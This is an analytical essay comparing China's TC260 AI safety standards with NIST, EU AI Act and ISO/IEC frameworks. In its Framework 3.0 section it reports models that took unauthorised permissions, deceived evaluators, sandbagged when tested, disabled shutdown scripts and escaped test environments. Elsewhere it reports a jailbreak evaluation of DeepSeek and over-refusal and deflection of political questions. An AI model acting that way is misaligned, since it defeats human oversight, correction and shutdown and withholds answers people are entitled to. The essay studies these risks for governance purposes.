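# Do China's TC260 AI safety standards converge with Western AI standards?

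## The standards being compared and what convergence would mean

TC260 (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity) writes China's cybersecurity standards, which since 2024 have included requirements for generative AI. The United States, the European Union and the international standards organisations ISO and IEC have also issued documents on managing AI risks. Readers disagree about whether the Chinese and Western documents are converging. Some think China's rules exist mainly to control content and so have no real counterpart abroad. Others think the two sides increasingly name the same dangers, and that political content is one concern among several.

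Whether the standards converge directly affects any company that offers the same model in China and the EU. China's requirements cover generative AI services for the mainland public. Dhiman points out in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) that the EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a system on the EU market. If the two sets of requirements largely match, the company can use the same tests and evidence for both. If only the wording is similar, it has to run two safety programmes, and one regulator may not accept work done for the other. Convergence also matters to governments, because officials who want to negotiate limits on dangerous AI systems need to know whether Chinese documents use "AI safety" in the same sense they do.

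### TC260 and its place in the state

TC260 is a committee of the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the state standards authority. According to SESEC (2024), the office of a European standards expert posted to China, TC260's leaders are the SAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The CAC seems to be the most important of the three for AI. One of its deputy directors, Wang Jingtao, chairs TC260, according to a meeting agenda from SESEC (2026).

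This arrangement dates back at least to the first meeting of TC260's second committee. A CAC vice minister was already the chair, and the vice-chairmen included officials from the Ministry of Public Security and the State Secrecy Bureau, according to *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation*, published at the time by USITO, which represents American technology companies in China. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state body, housed the secretariat then and still does.

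CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated GB/T 45654-2025, China's 2025 national standard for generative AI services, into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard's preface lists 41 drafting organisations. Some are state bodies, such as the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and others are universities, including Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan. A large share are companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, so firms that must meet the requirements helped to write them.

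Foreign firms have been much less involved in the drafting. For the 2024 predecessor of that standard, TC260 held closed-door briefings where companies could question the drafters, but it took no formal comments there and invited feedback by email. SESEC found no European company among the principal drafters. TC260 then called for drafters for the full national standard, which in principle allowed foreign firms to take part, but all 41 names on the final list are Chinese. Foreign access may be improving slightly. A new TC260 working group on AI, launched in spring 2026 under the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has 89 member organisations. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) lists the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens among them. Membership lets these subsidiaries join the discussions, but that gives them much less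 influence than drafting the standards would.

### Anquan: one word for safety and security

The Chinese titles of these documents all contain the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security", so English translators have to choose between them. The official English title of the 2025 national standard is "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". CSET's translators nevertheless used "safety" in most places, reasoning that the text deals mainly with preventing accidents and unforeseen problems (safety) and much less with deliberate abuse or sabotage (security).

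That choice is defensible, but it does not cover much of the 2025 national standard, which concerns "illegal and unhealthy information", a category in Chinese internet regulation. A chatbot that repeats a banned opinion has neither had an accident nor been sabotaged. TC260 itself is inconsistent, using "security" in the English title of the 2025 national standard and "safety" in that of its other main publication on the subject, the AI Safety Governance Framework. A single principle in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses *anquan* for risks to the lawful rights of the public, the public interest, national security and the survival of humanity. An English reader who sees "AI safety" in the title of a Chinese standard therefore cannot tell from the term alone whether the subject is leaked data, forbidden speech or a system that escapes human control.

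### The Chinese documents and the force of filing

Chinese national standards carry one of two prefixes. GB marks a mandatory standard and GB/T a recommended one. Both kinds appear in SESEC's *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026), where most of the newest entries are GB/T and a rule on wiping information from electronic products is GB. TC260 also publishes material that is not a national standard at all. The documents that matter here are these:

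- **February 2024:** the 2024 Basic Requirements (TC260-003), a technical document that TC260 released in its own name.
- **September 2024, 2025 and 2026:** versions 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework ("the Framework"), non-binding guidance.
- **April 2025:** the 2025 national standard (GB/T 45654-2025), successor to the 2024 Basic Requirements, recommended, in effect since 1 November 2025.
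- **In preparation:** two mandatory GB standards, one for AI services that imitate human companions and one for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools.

SESEC explains that the first of these was a technical document because companies needed something to comply with quickly, and a technical document doesn't require the open call for drafters that a national standard does. SESEC also reports that the working group's leaders expect the mandatory standard on human-like services to be approved in April 2027. The other mandatory standard, on agents, has met objections that there is no settled definition of an agent and that binding rules at this stage could hold the technology back.

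Every TC260 document on AI safety in this list that is already in use is formally optional, but a procedure called filing changes that in practice. Article 17 of a binding regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, provides for a security assessment, and TC260's text supplies the content of that assessment. The provider tests its training data and model against the requirements, writes up the results, and submits the report to the regulator when it files the service. The regulator can then judge the report by the same text. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), CSET's translation of the 2024 Basic Requirements, instructs providers to assess and report, and states that the document gives the authorities a reference for judging safety. It also requires anyone who builds a service on another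 company's foundation model to choose a model already on file, which puts pressure on the model developer as well.

The 2025 national standard keeps this role. Its introduction lists support for filing as one purpose and identifies services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people as the main target. A provider could in theory ignore a GB/T standard and try to satisfy the regulator another way, but it would have to defend departing from the standard the regulator itself uses. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes Chinese national standards as usually not mandatory but a good reference point for companies that must carry out the laws. CSET doubts, however, that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 text while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

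Unlike the 2025 national standard, the Framework does not require providers to file an assessment against it. It still has official weight, because TC260 drew up version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, with help from the CAC's data and technology centre among others, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a benchmark that regulators may follow. This matters for the comparison because the Framework and the national standard can differ, and companies have to meet only the standard to complete their filing.

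### The American, European and international documents

The American counterpart is the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (NIST AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities and applies at every stage. The other three apply to particular systems. "Map" means working out where the risks lie, "measure" means assessing them, and "manage" means acting on the result. In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which Dhiman summarises as twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions.

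NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 NIST still described the new version as in progress, and at the end of September its topic page on AI, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework under its old name. Version 1.0 is therefore the text to compare. Removing the references to misinformation would, however, move the American text further from TC260's Framework 3.0, which includes false content in training data among its risks.

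American law has given the NIST AI RMF only patchy support. Dhiman notes that federal agencies refer to it and that Colorado's original AI Act recognised it, together with ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for a legal defence. This defence was the closest American parallel to the way filing gives force to a Chinese standard, but Colorado repealed and replaced the statute in 2026.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes the law's aims as safety, fundamental rights and human-centred AI. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans nine practices, including social scoring. Rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. The heaviest obligations cover high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them from August 2026 to December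 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the amendment at the end of June.

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, the authorities presume that it has met the matching legal requirement. This is called a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management systems, came out only in October 2026. The Commission has not even requested standards for general-purpose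 models. It points providers of these models to the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code they can use to show compliance, but the code does not bring the presumption of conformity.

The international documents come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint committee of ISO and IEC for AI. Its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and routines for improvement. Accredited auditors grant certification, which is voluntary and typically lasts three years with yearly checks. A certificate shows that a company's management of its AI work meets these requirements, but not that any particular model is safe. As Dhiman observes, the standard leaves the definition of an unacceptable risk to context, contract or law.

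### Three senses of convergence

These Western and international texts are already linked. NIST made alignment with ISO/IEC standards a priority and published crosswalks, tables that match parts of one document to parts of another. Dhiman finds such tables useful but sometimes misleading, because they hide differences in legal status, scope and what counts as a risk. This is a greater concern when comparing Chinese standards with Western ones. A table can match a TC260 clause to a NIST clause because both mention privacy, and a reader may assume that they also agree on everything else.

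The loosest kind of convergence is overlap between the lists of risks. China's 2025 national standard lists 31 risks, and NIST's Generative AI Profile lists twelve risk areas. Naming a risk commits nobody to much, but a shared list is of some use to diplomats, who cannot negotiate over a danger that one side does not recognise.

Convergence on tests and thresholds is more demanding, because the standards would have to agree on how a provider shows that a risk is under control and what result is good enough. China's 2025 national standard sets numerical pass marks, while the NIST AI RMF has none and an ISO/IEC 42001 audit looks at procedures. Convergence here would probably save the most money for a company with limited engineering time, since two regulators can worry about the same risk and still require separate evidence for it.

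The standards also differ in legal purpose. In China, a good assessment helps a provider get through filing, in a system that focuses mainly on services that can sway public opinion. In the EU, a harmonised standard helps a provider show compliance with a law about safety and fundamental rights. An American company that follows the NIST AI RMF mostly does so for its own reasons. Purposes can differ even when the testing method is identical, because a test for forbidden output works in much the same way whatever the law forbids.

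By this measure, the Western documents have not fully converged with each other either. A European statute and a voluntary American framework differ in purpose, and neither works like an ISO/IEC certificate. It would be odd to expect TC260's standards to be closer to the Western documents than those documents are to each other.

A proposal before TC260 in 2026, on the personal information of people who use AI, shows how standards can converge in one sense but not another. SESEC describes it as aligned with the EU's data protection law and AI Act, the NIST AI RMF and an ISO/IEC privacy standard because all of them centre on protecting personal information, which is agreement about a risk. The proposal would also require that users be able to withdraw their data from training within four clicks, and SESEC cites no foreign equivalent for that requirement.

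## The case for divergence: requirements built around content control

Analysts who doubt that the standards are converging usually start with what Chinese providers have to test. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that "AI safety" in China means keeping AI in line with "core socialist values" and state stability, not protecting users. Much of its evidence comes from the 2025 national standard and its thresholds for forbidden content. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) makes a similar argument and calls the belief that both sides have the same worries an "imagined convergence".

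Few analysts hold this view without qualifying it. Colville grants that some of the listed risks match international ones. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) links the standards to Chinese leaders' concern about output the Communist Party finds objectionable, but adds that other countries also recognise risks such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement. In *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, Geopolitechs described the focus of the 2024 Basic Requirements as "content safety (or ideological security)", but expected the clearer rules to help the industry. Sheehan and Singer see Chinese concern about other risks growing, but even they write of the Party's "unwavering focus" on content in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

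Ryan and colleagues come closest to arguing without qualification that the requirements are built around content control, but the standard's text doesn't fully support them. The same standard also protects personal data, lets parents limit their children's use and lists nine kinds of discrimination. The argument is stronger when it is about emphasis, because TC260 names many risks but reserves its most detailed checks for political and social content.

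### The checks in the 2024 Basic Requirements

The 2024 Basic Requirements sort 31 risks into five groups and treat the groups differently. The table gives the minimums in CSET's translation.

| Group | Risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk | "Must refuse" test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | 200 | 50 | Yes |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | Yes |
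| Commercial violations | 5 | None | 20 | No |
| Violations of personal rights | 7 | None | 20 | No |
| Unreliable output in sensitive uses | 2 | None | 20 | No |

The "socialist core values" group is broader than its name. It includes subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography, false information and anything else the law prohibits.

The checks begin with training data. The provider has to assess each source before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", mainly meaning content that contains a risk from the first four groups, the provider can't use that source. A foreign news site that reports heavily on Chinese dissidents could therefore be excluded entirely, including its unrelated coverage, such as sports. The provider repeats the check after collection and then filters the remaining data.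 People inspect at least 4,000 random items from the full training set, and 96% have to be free of all 31 risks. Software-assisted sampling covers at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that sample has to pass.

The provider also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it should update monthly. The questions cover all 31 risks, but the keywords need to cover only the first two groups of risks. Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions it should refuse, again from the first two groups, and the other contains questions it should answer, including some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

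The sizes of the keyword library and the main question bank are recommendations, so missing them doesn't affect the overall result. The pass marks are requirements, although a provider that uses a different measure can try to prove that it is equally effective.

The May 2024 draft kept this structure. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise called political censorship the draft's "bottom line". This is mostly right, but discrimination gets nearly the same treatment. The extra checks cover contentious speech in general, with politics as the top priority.

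The standard doesn't include the test questions. A sample set published in 2024 by a Fudan University laboratory and the China Electronics Standardization Institute suggests how broadly testers can read the risks. Ryan and colleagues found that it classes questions about planning a peaceful demonstration, or criticising policy without breaking the law, as violations of socialist values. Colville found that it treats Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". The set is not part of the standard, and providers build their own question banks, but the Standardization Institute's interpretation carries weight because it helped draft the standard.

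### A worked example, and what the pass mark misses

Suppose a provider wants to file a new chatbot. It draws 1,000 questions at random from its question bank and has staff read the chatbot's answers. An answer fails if it contains any of the 31 risks. At least 90% of the answers must pass, so up to 100 may fail. The provider repeats the test with keywords and again with a classification model, a program trained to sort content into categories. Finally, the chatbot must refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions and may refuse at most 15 of 300 permitted ones.

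The requirements may be stricter in practice. Bit Wise cites a claim by NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, that provincial CAC offices often demand better scores than the standard requires. NetEase recommends a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%. The authorities also run their own tests before launch.

The 90% mark is an average across all the risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 50 on separatism, a random draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A chatbot could fail all 25, pass everything else and score 97.5%. It might also pass the refusal test. If a bank of 500 questions contains the minimum of 20 on separatism, a draw of 300 will include about 12, and a chatbot can answer up to 15 forbidden questions and still pass.

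An average failure rate can still suit content moderation. A public chatbot produces a huge number of answers, most banned sentences do limited damage individually, and keyword filters and monitoring staff catch some of what the model lets through. A regulator therefore mainly needs to know how often the system fails.

The qualified rate is much less informative about harms where one failure could be a disaster. A model that gave working instructions for a biological weapon once in 1,000 answers would have a qualified rate of 99.9%. Even zero failures in 1,000 random questions is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 answers in every million.

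People seeking dangerous help also don't ask random questions. Bit Wise points out that the tests use simple questions and answers and don't deliberately try to trick the model, although a separate Chinese standard on machine learning deals with such attacks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American comparison models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Colville counts R1-0528 among the chatbots approved for use in China. The service that Chinese users see may have extra filters, but TC260's question tests would not reveal this weakness in the model.

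### What the 2025 national standard changed

The 2025 national standard keeps most of the numbers from 2024 but lowers the formal status of many. In 2024 the risk list was in a "normative" appendix, which made it part of the requirements, and the tests had their own chapters. In CSET's translation of the 2025 text, the list and the test methods are in appendices "for reference", which now also hold the question banks, the 96% and 98% thresholds for training data, and the two refusal rates. Ryan and colleagues overstate the status of several of these figures by presenting them as plain obligations.

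The 5% limit on data sources and the 90% qualified rate stayed in the main text. The definition of the qualified rate refers to the appendix, and the rate is meaningless without the 31 risks listed there, so the move changes less than it might seem to. A provider has more room to propose another test method, but it still has to keep out the same content.

The main text of the new version omits two of the more openly political instructions in the 2024 Basic Requirements: to guide models towards "positive" content, and not to train on information that Chinese cybersecurity rules block. The new version adds regular checks for backdoors (hidden ways to manipulate a model) and rules for models that run on a user's own device. These are ordinary security concerns, though on-device models must also screen their output with tools such as keyword libraries.

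### The 31 risks beside NIST's twelve

The law firm DLA Piper (2024) summarizes the twelve risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile as unique to generative AI or made worse by it. Seven have a clear match in TC260's list.

| NIST area | Closest match in TC260's 31 risks |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | None |
| Confabulation (false output presented as fact) | Grossly inaccurate content |
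| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, harm to health |
| Data privacy | Privacy and personal information |
| Environmental impacts | None |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Nine kinds of discrimination |
| Human-AI configuration, such as over-reliance | None, though other clauses limit children's use |
| Information integrity | False and harmful information |
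| Information security | None, though other clauses cover attacks on the system |
| Intellectual property | Intellectual property and trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Obscenity and pornography |
| Value chain and component integration | None, though other clauses require traceable data |

Roughly two-thirds of TC260's 31 risks fit under a NIST heading. The main exceptions are subversion of state power, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, and the catch-all for other illegal content. Unfair competition and breaches of business ethics also have no NIST counterpart, but they have little to do with censorship.

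This supports the reply that most of TC260's list is familiar abroad. It doesn't rebut the argument about emphasis, because the risks with no Western counterpart are in the group with the most demanding checks. Some matches are also less close than they look. For example, TC260 judges accuracy partly by "mainstream perception", which on a political question could mean the official view.

The mismatch over weapons matters at least as much as the mismatch over politics. The 2024 text mentions biological weapons only in a general clause, so a provider could pass every test on TC260's list without measuring whether its model helps someone make a pathogen.

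### Political content in Chinese models

Chinese models avoid questions about Chinese politics more than American models do. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), a peer-reviewed study, tested nine models, four of them Chinese, on 145 questions about Chinese politics and asked each question in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from censored social media events, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%, while the other models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The gap narrowed on 30 topics that were less sensitive, so general caution or weaker technology can't fully explain it.

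Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a Chinese setting more directly in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests about lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the English requests set in China and 24% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. American models refused 23% and 0%, respectively. The Chinese models' gap was much smaller when the requests were in Chinese, partly because the models more often deflected them, for instance by sending the user to official channels, instead of refusing outright.

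Government testers have looked at state narratives as well as refusals. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that DeepSeek's repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives. The absolute rates were modest, and TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one dataset DeepSeek V3.1 matched such narratives in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones. In a later test with more questions, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* put the Chinese model's agreement with Party talking points at about 7% in English and 26% in Chinese. CAISI works for a government that describes DeepSeek as an adversary's technology, but the independent studies support the same conclusion.

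It is less clear how far the effect extends beyond China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, an experiment on questions about other countries, found Party messaging in about a third of Kimi's answers on sensitive topics and a quarter of DeepSeek's. Liu and colleagues found that refusals depended heavily on whether the request concerned China. These findings are compatible because a model may answer a question about another country and still include Party messaging.

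Western models also restrict political content and show ideological leanings. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Chinese models refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, but Google's Gemini also had a high overall refusal rate when used through its own interface. Ryan and colleagues tested politically sensitive images and found the strongest censorship in Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, though ChatGPT also moderated its answers. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures and found ideological differences between regions and among American models.

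None of this work traces the behaviour to TC260's standards. Pan and Xu say that their study doesn't establish regulation as the cause, and Liu and colleagues can't separate the effects of regulation from those of training data or developers' choices. Three of Pan and Xu's four Chinese models also date from 2023, before TC260 issued the 2024 Basic Requirements, so the final text can't explain those three models' refusals. The studies support a weaker claim, that Chinese models are products of a wider system of political control and that TC260's tests fit that system.

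### How far the other replies go

Defenders of the standard can point out that it limits over-refusal. A model that refuses every question mentioning China would fail the test of permitted questions, some of which must concern the country's political system and history. This limit is useful. Pan and Xu report that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, the kind of failure the limit should discourage.

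But the cap applies only to questions that the provider has classed as permitted. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. If a provider puts such requests in the forbidden bank, refusing them improves its score. The cap may also miss deflection, since reciting official policy instead of answering may not count as a refusal.

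A better reply is that the rules cover only services offered to the public, not models that a company uses only for internal research. A standard written for public chatbots will naturally pay more attention to speech than a general framework such as the NIST AI RMF, so some of the contrast comes from comparing documents with different purposes. The rules can still have effects beyond the services they cover. Ryan and colleagues got refusals from Chinese models even when American companies hosted them, which suggests that some of the censorship is in the models themselves.

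Western governments set content rules as well. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce risks that include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections. Holocaust denial is a crime in several member states, so European law sometimes forbids political speech. However, the Digital Services Act also makes platforms assess the risk to freedom of expression, so it treats the loss of lawful criticism as a harm in its own right. TC260's list of risks does not include an equivalent harm.

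The American example is weaker. A July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" (Federal Register, 2025) requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. This puts political pressure on model outputs, and a customer as large as the government can influence products that everyone uses. But Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order's statement that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. An American company that ignores the order may lose federal sales, but it can still offer its chatbot to the public.

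## The case for convergence: a growing list of shared risks

TC260's list of 31 risks has no entry for help with weapons or for AI that escapes human control. TC260 covers both in the Framework, and analysts who see the standards converging rely mostly on that document.

When version 1.0 of TC260's framework came out, the newsletter AI Safety in China, published by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, described it as "including frontier risks", meaning dangers from the most advanced models. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng said TC260 discussed these risks extensively, but that it remained to be seen how they would enter the final standards. Two years later, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that worried researchers at Anthropic,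 the American AI developer.

The argument for convergence is that officials and experts in China and the West now expect advanced models to spread weapons knowledge, make cyberattacks easier and perhaps resist human control. They describe these dangers in similar words and propose some similar safeguards. On this view, political censorship is a real difference but a separate matter, because two governments can discuss biological weapons without agreeing on what a chatbot may say about Taiwan.

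### How the Framework is built

In all three versions, TC260 classifies the risks, recommends technical countermeasures and then sets out broader governance measures. The technical countermeasures in *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* are mostly work for developers, such as writing secure software, improving training data, and evaluating and monitoring their systems, while the governance measures are mostly work for institutions. Sheehan and Singer highlight one governance measure from version 2.0, a call to establish an AI safety assessment system, and add that the science of measuring AI risks is immature in China and elsewhere.

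For example, TC260 warns in version 2.0 that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. As the matching countermeasure, it tells developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of the training set. An assessment system could then check whether they had done so.

The NIST AI RMF largely leaves each organisation to work out which risks it faces, whereas TC260's Framework provides a list of risks. This makes the Framework easier to compare with other lists, but it also commits TC260 to a view of what is dangerous.

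### From 1.0 to 3.0

Version 1.0 divides risks into inherent risks, which come from the technology itself (such as biased training data), and application risks, which come from how people use it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this version as more like a "declaration" of goals and principles, but reports that it already mentioned access to nuclear and biochemical weapons knowledge and, as an extreme scenario, a self-aware AI beyond human control. Later versions therefore mostly added detail on catastrophic risks rather than introducing them.

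Version 2.0 made wider social effects a third group, called derivative risks. Sheehan and Singer find three substantial changes in it:

- **Open-weight models.** These are models whose trained parameters anyone can download. TC260 warns that defects in one can pass to every product built on it, and that criminals can more easily train "malicious models" of their own. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of such risks, but find the countermeasure, better assessment of how flaws spread, unsatisfying.
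- **Work and society.** Version 1.0 had only a vague line about changing views on employment, fertility and education. In 2.0 TC260 predicts a significant fall in demand for traditional labour. It also worries that people will lose the ability to learn independently or become emotionally dependent on AI.
- **Catastrophic risks.** TC260 goes into more depth on weapons knowledge and puts human control first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI. For extreme situations it recommends "circuit breakers" and "one-click control", which would let people stop a system quickly.

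Version 2.0 also introduced a scheme for grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. An agent that handles payments for a national bank would presumably rank much higher on all three than a small shop's customer-service chatbot. Regulators are supposed to adapt the scheme to their own sectors. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* attributes most of the changes in this version to the grading scheme and the finer classification of risks. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes a shift from a static list to governance over a system's whole life cycle.

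TC260 published version 3.0 of the Framework as a single document in Chinese and English. A new section on AI agents covers stolen credentials, excessive permissions, tampered tools and corrupted memory. Another covers embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot. Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar who called the Framework a benchmark for regulators, explained these additions in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), saying that an agent's online actions can now directly affect the physical world.

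The most striking additions concern models that work against the people in charge of them. TC260 warns that a model pursuing a goal may acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, did worse on purpose once they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real external systems to improve their scores.

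TC260 classes this behaviour as an inherent risk of models, alongside ordinary faults such as made-up answers. In version 1.0, TC260 treated uncontrollable AI as a future danger. Listing it as a present defect brings TC260 much closer to how Western safety researchers discuss the problem.

TC260 goes further in the preface to 3.0. In the Chinese text, it writes that AI has *already* shown a self-accelerating tendency, with models optimising and recursively improving themselves, and asks whether the technology will outrun human foresight and control. English readers may see a softer claim. In a summary of Thorbecke's (2026) column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, AI only "may" show this trend. Thorbecke argues that the United States and China should slow their race and let companies and researchers share safety information directly.

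Chinese experts also draw on their own tests, not only on foreign reports. Hu Naying works on safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu writes that CAICT's tests found some advanced models exceeding their authorisation and attacking real systems under certain conditions. Hu thinks the risk is spreading from harmful content to autonomous behaviour, though the incidents don't show that AI is generally out of control.

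Parts of version 3.0 diverge from Western standards. TC260 still worries that bad training data or a malicious prompt will make a model produce "illegal information", a category that in China includes political speech. It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk and accuses certain countries of using them to maliciously block the global AI supply chain. American officials, by contrast, defend their controls on advanced chips as a security measure.

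NIST's "value chain" risk is about flaws in components from other suppliers. TC260 has a matching entry on component security, but its "supply chain" entry is about being cut off by a foreign government. A crosswalk can hide this kind of mismatch, although the mismatch doesn't cancel the agreement on other risks.

### The Framework beside the EU Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice covers the most capable general-purpose models and names four systemic risks that their providers must always assess. The table lists each risk beside the closest wording from TC260.

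| Risk in the EU Code | Nearest wording from TC260 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents | Loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons (2.0) | Close, though TC260 adds missiles and the Code adds radiological weapons |
| Loss of control | Models that deceive evaluators, hide abilities, refuse instructions or take resources without permission; self-improving AI (3.0) | Very close |
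| Large-scale cyberattacks | AI that lets unskilled people launch complex attacks; agents that attack on their own initiative (3.0) | Very close |
| Harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers | Emotional dependence and manipulation in close contact with robots (3.0) | Weak |

Both documents use the English term "loss of control". In TC260's official translation, one of the Framework's five principles is "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". The documents also describe cyberattacks in similar terms, stressing that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs.

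Manipulation is the exception to this convergence. The European worry is that AI could distort what whole populations believe, whoever is behind it. Chinese regulators also care a great deal about mass persuasion, but they usually approach it through control of public opinion, so the political difference reappears here.

The measures match less well than the risks. A provider that signs the safety chapter agrees to define in advance which levels of risk it will accept, to test its model against them, and to report the results to the EU's AI Office. It also agrees to report serious incidents and, in many cases, to bring in independent evaluators. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows what one of the required documents might look like for a hypothetical developer.

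TC260's advice on weapons is thinner. It recommends removing dangerous data from training, which is a useful safeguard, especially for open-weight models, because users can remove a model's refusals more easily than they can restore knowledge it never had. But a developer could follow this advice without measuring how much its model helps an attacker. The advice also doesn't address TC260's concern about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside documents before answering, because a model trained on clean data can still retrieve a dangerous document.

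The emergency stop in version 2.0 has a similar weakness, since it works only if the system can't interfere with it. By version 3.0, TC260 was citing models that had disabled their shutdown scripts. Hu argues that telling a model not to go online is no substitute for disconnecting it from the network, and recommends safeguards that work independently of the model. Hu also calls for independent tests before the release of highly autonomous models, which would bring Chinese practice closer to the Code.

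Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV News that China still needs regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. On paper, that system would resemble European practice. But Hu writes that methods for testing dangerous autonomous abilities still need work.

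European evaluators face some of the same difficulties. If a model can recognise a test and hide what it can do, the results are unreliable in Europe as well as China. The Code's advantage is that providers have to produce evidence and defend it to a regulator.

### Who the Framework is for

Sheehan and Singer take seriously the possibility that TC260 wrote the Framework mainly to impress foreigners. If it did, the list of shared risks would be weak evidence of what future Chinese rules will cover. In version 2.0, TC260 describes the first version as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal from 2023. TC260 also published official English translations of both versions and called for countries to share information about new threats.

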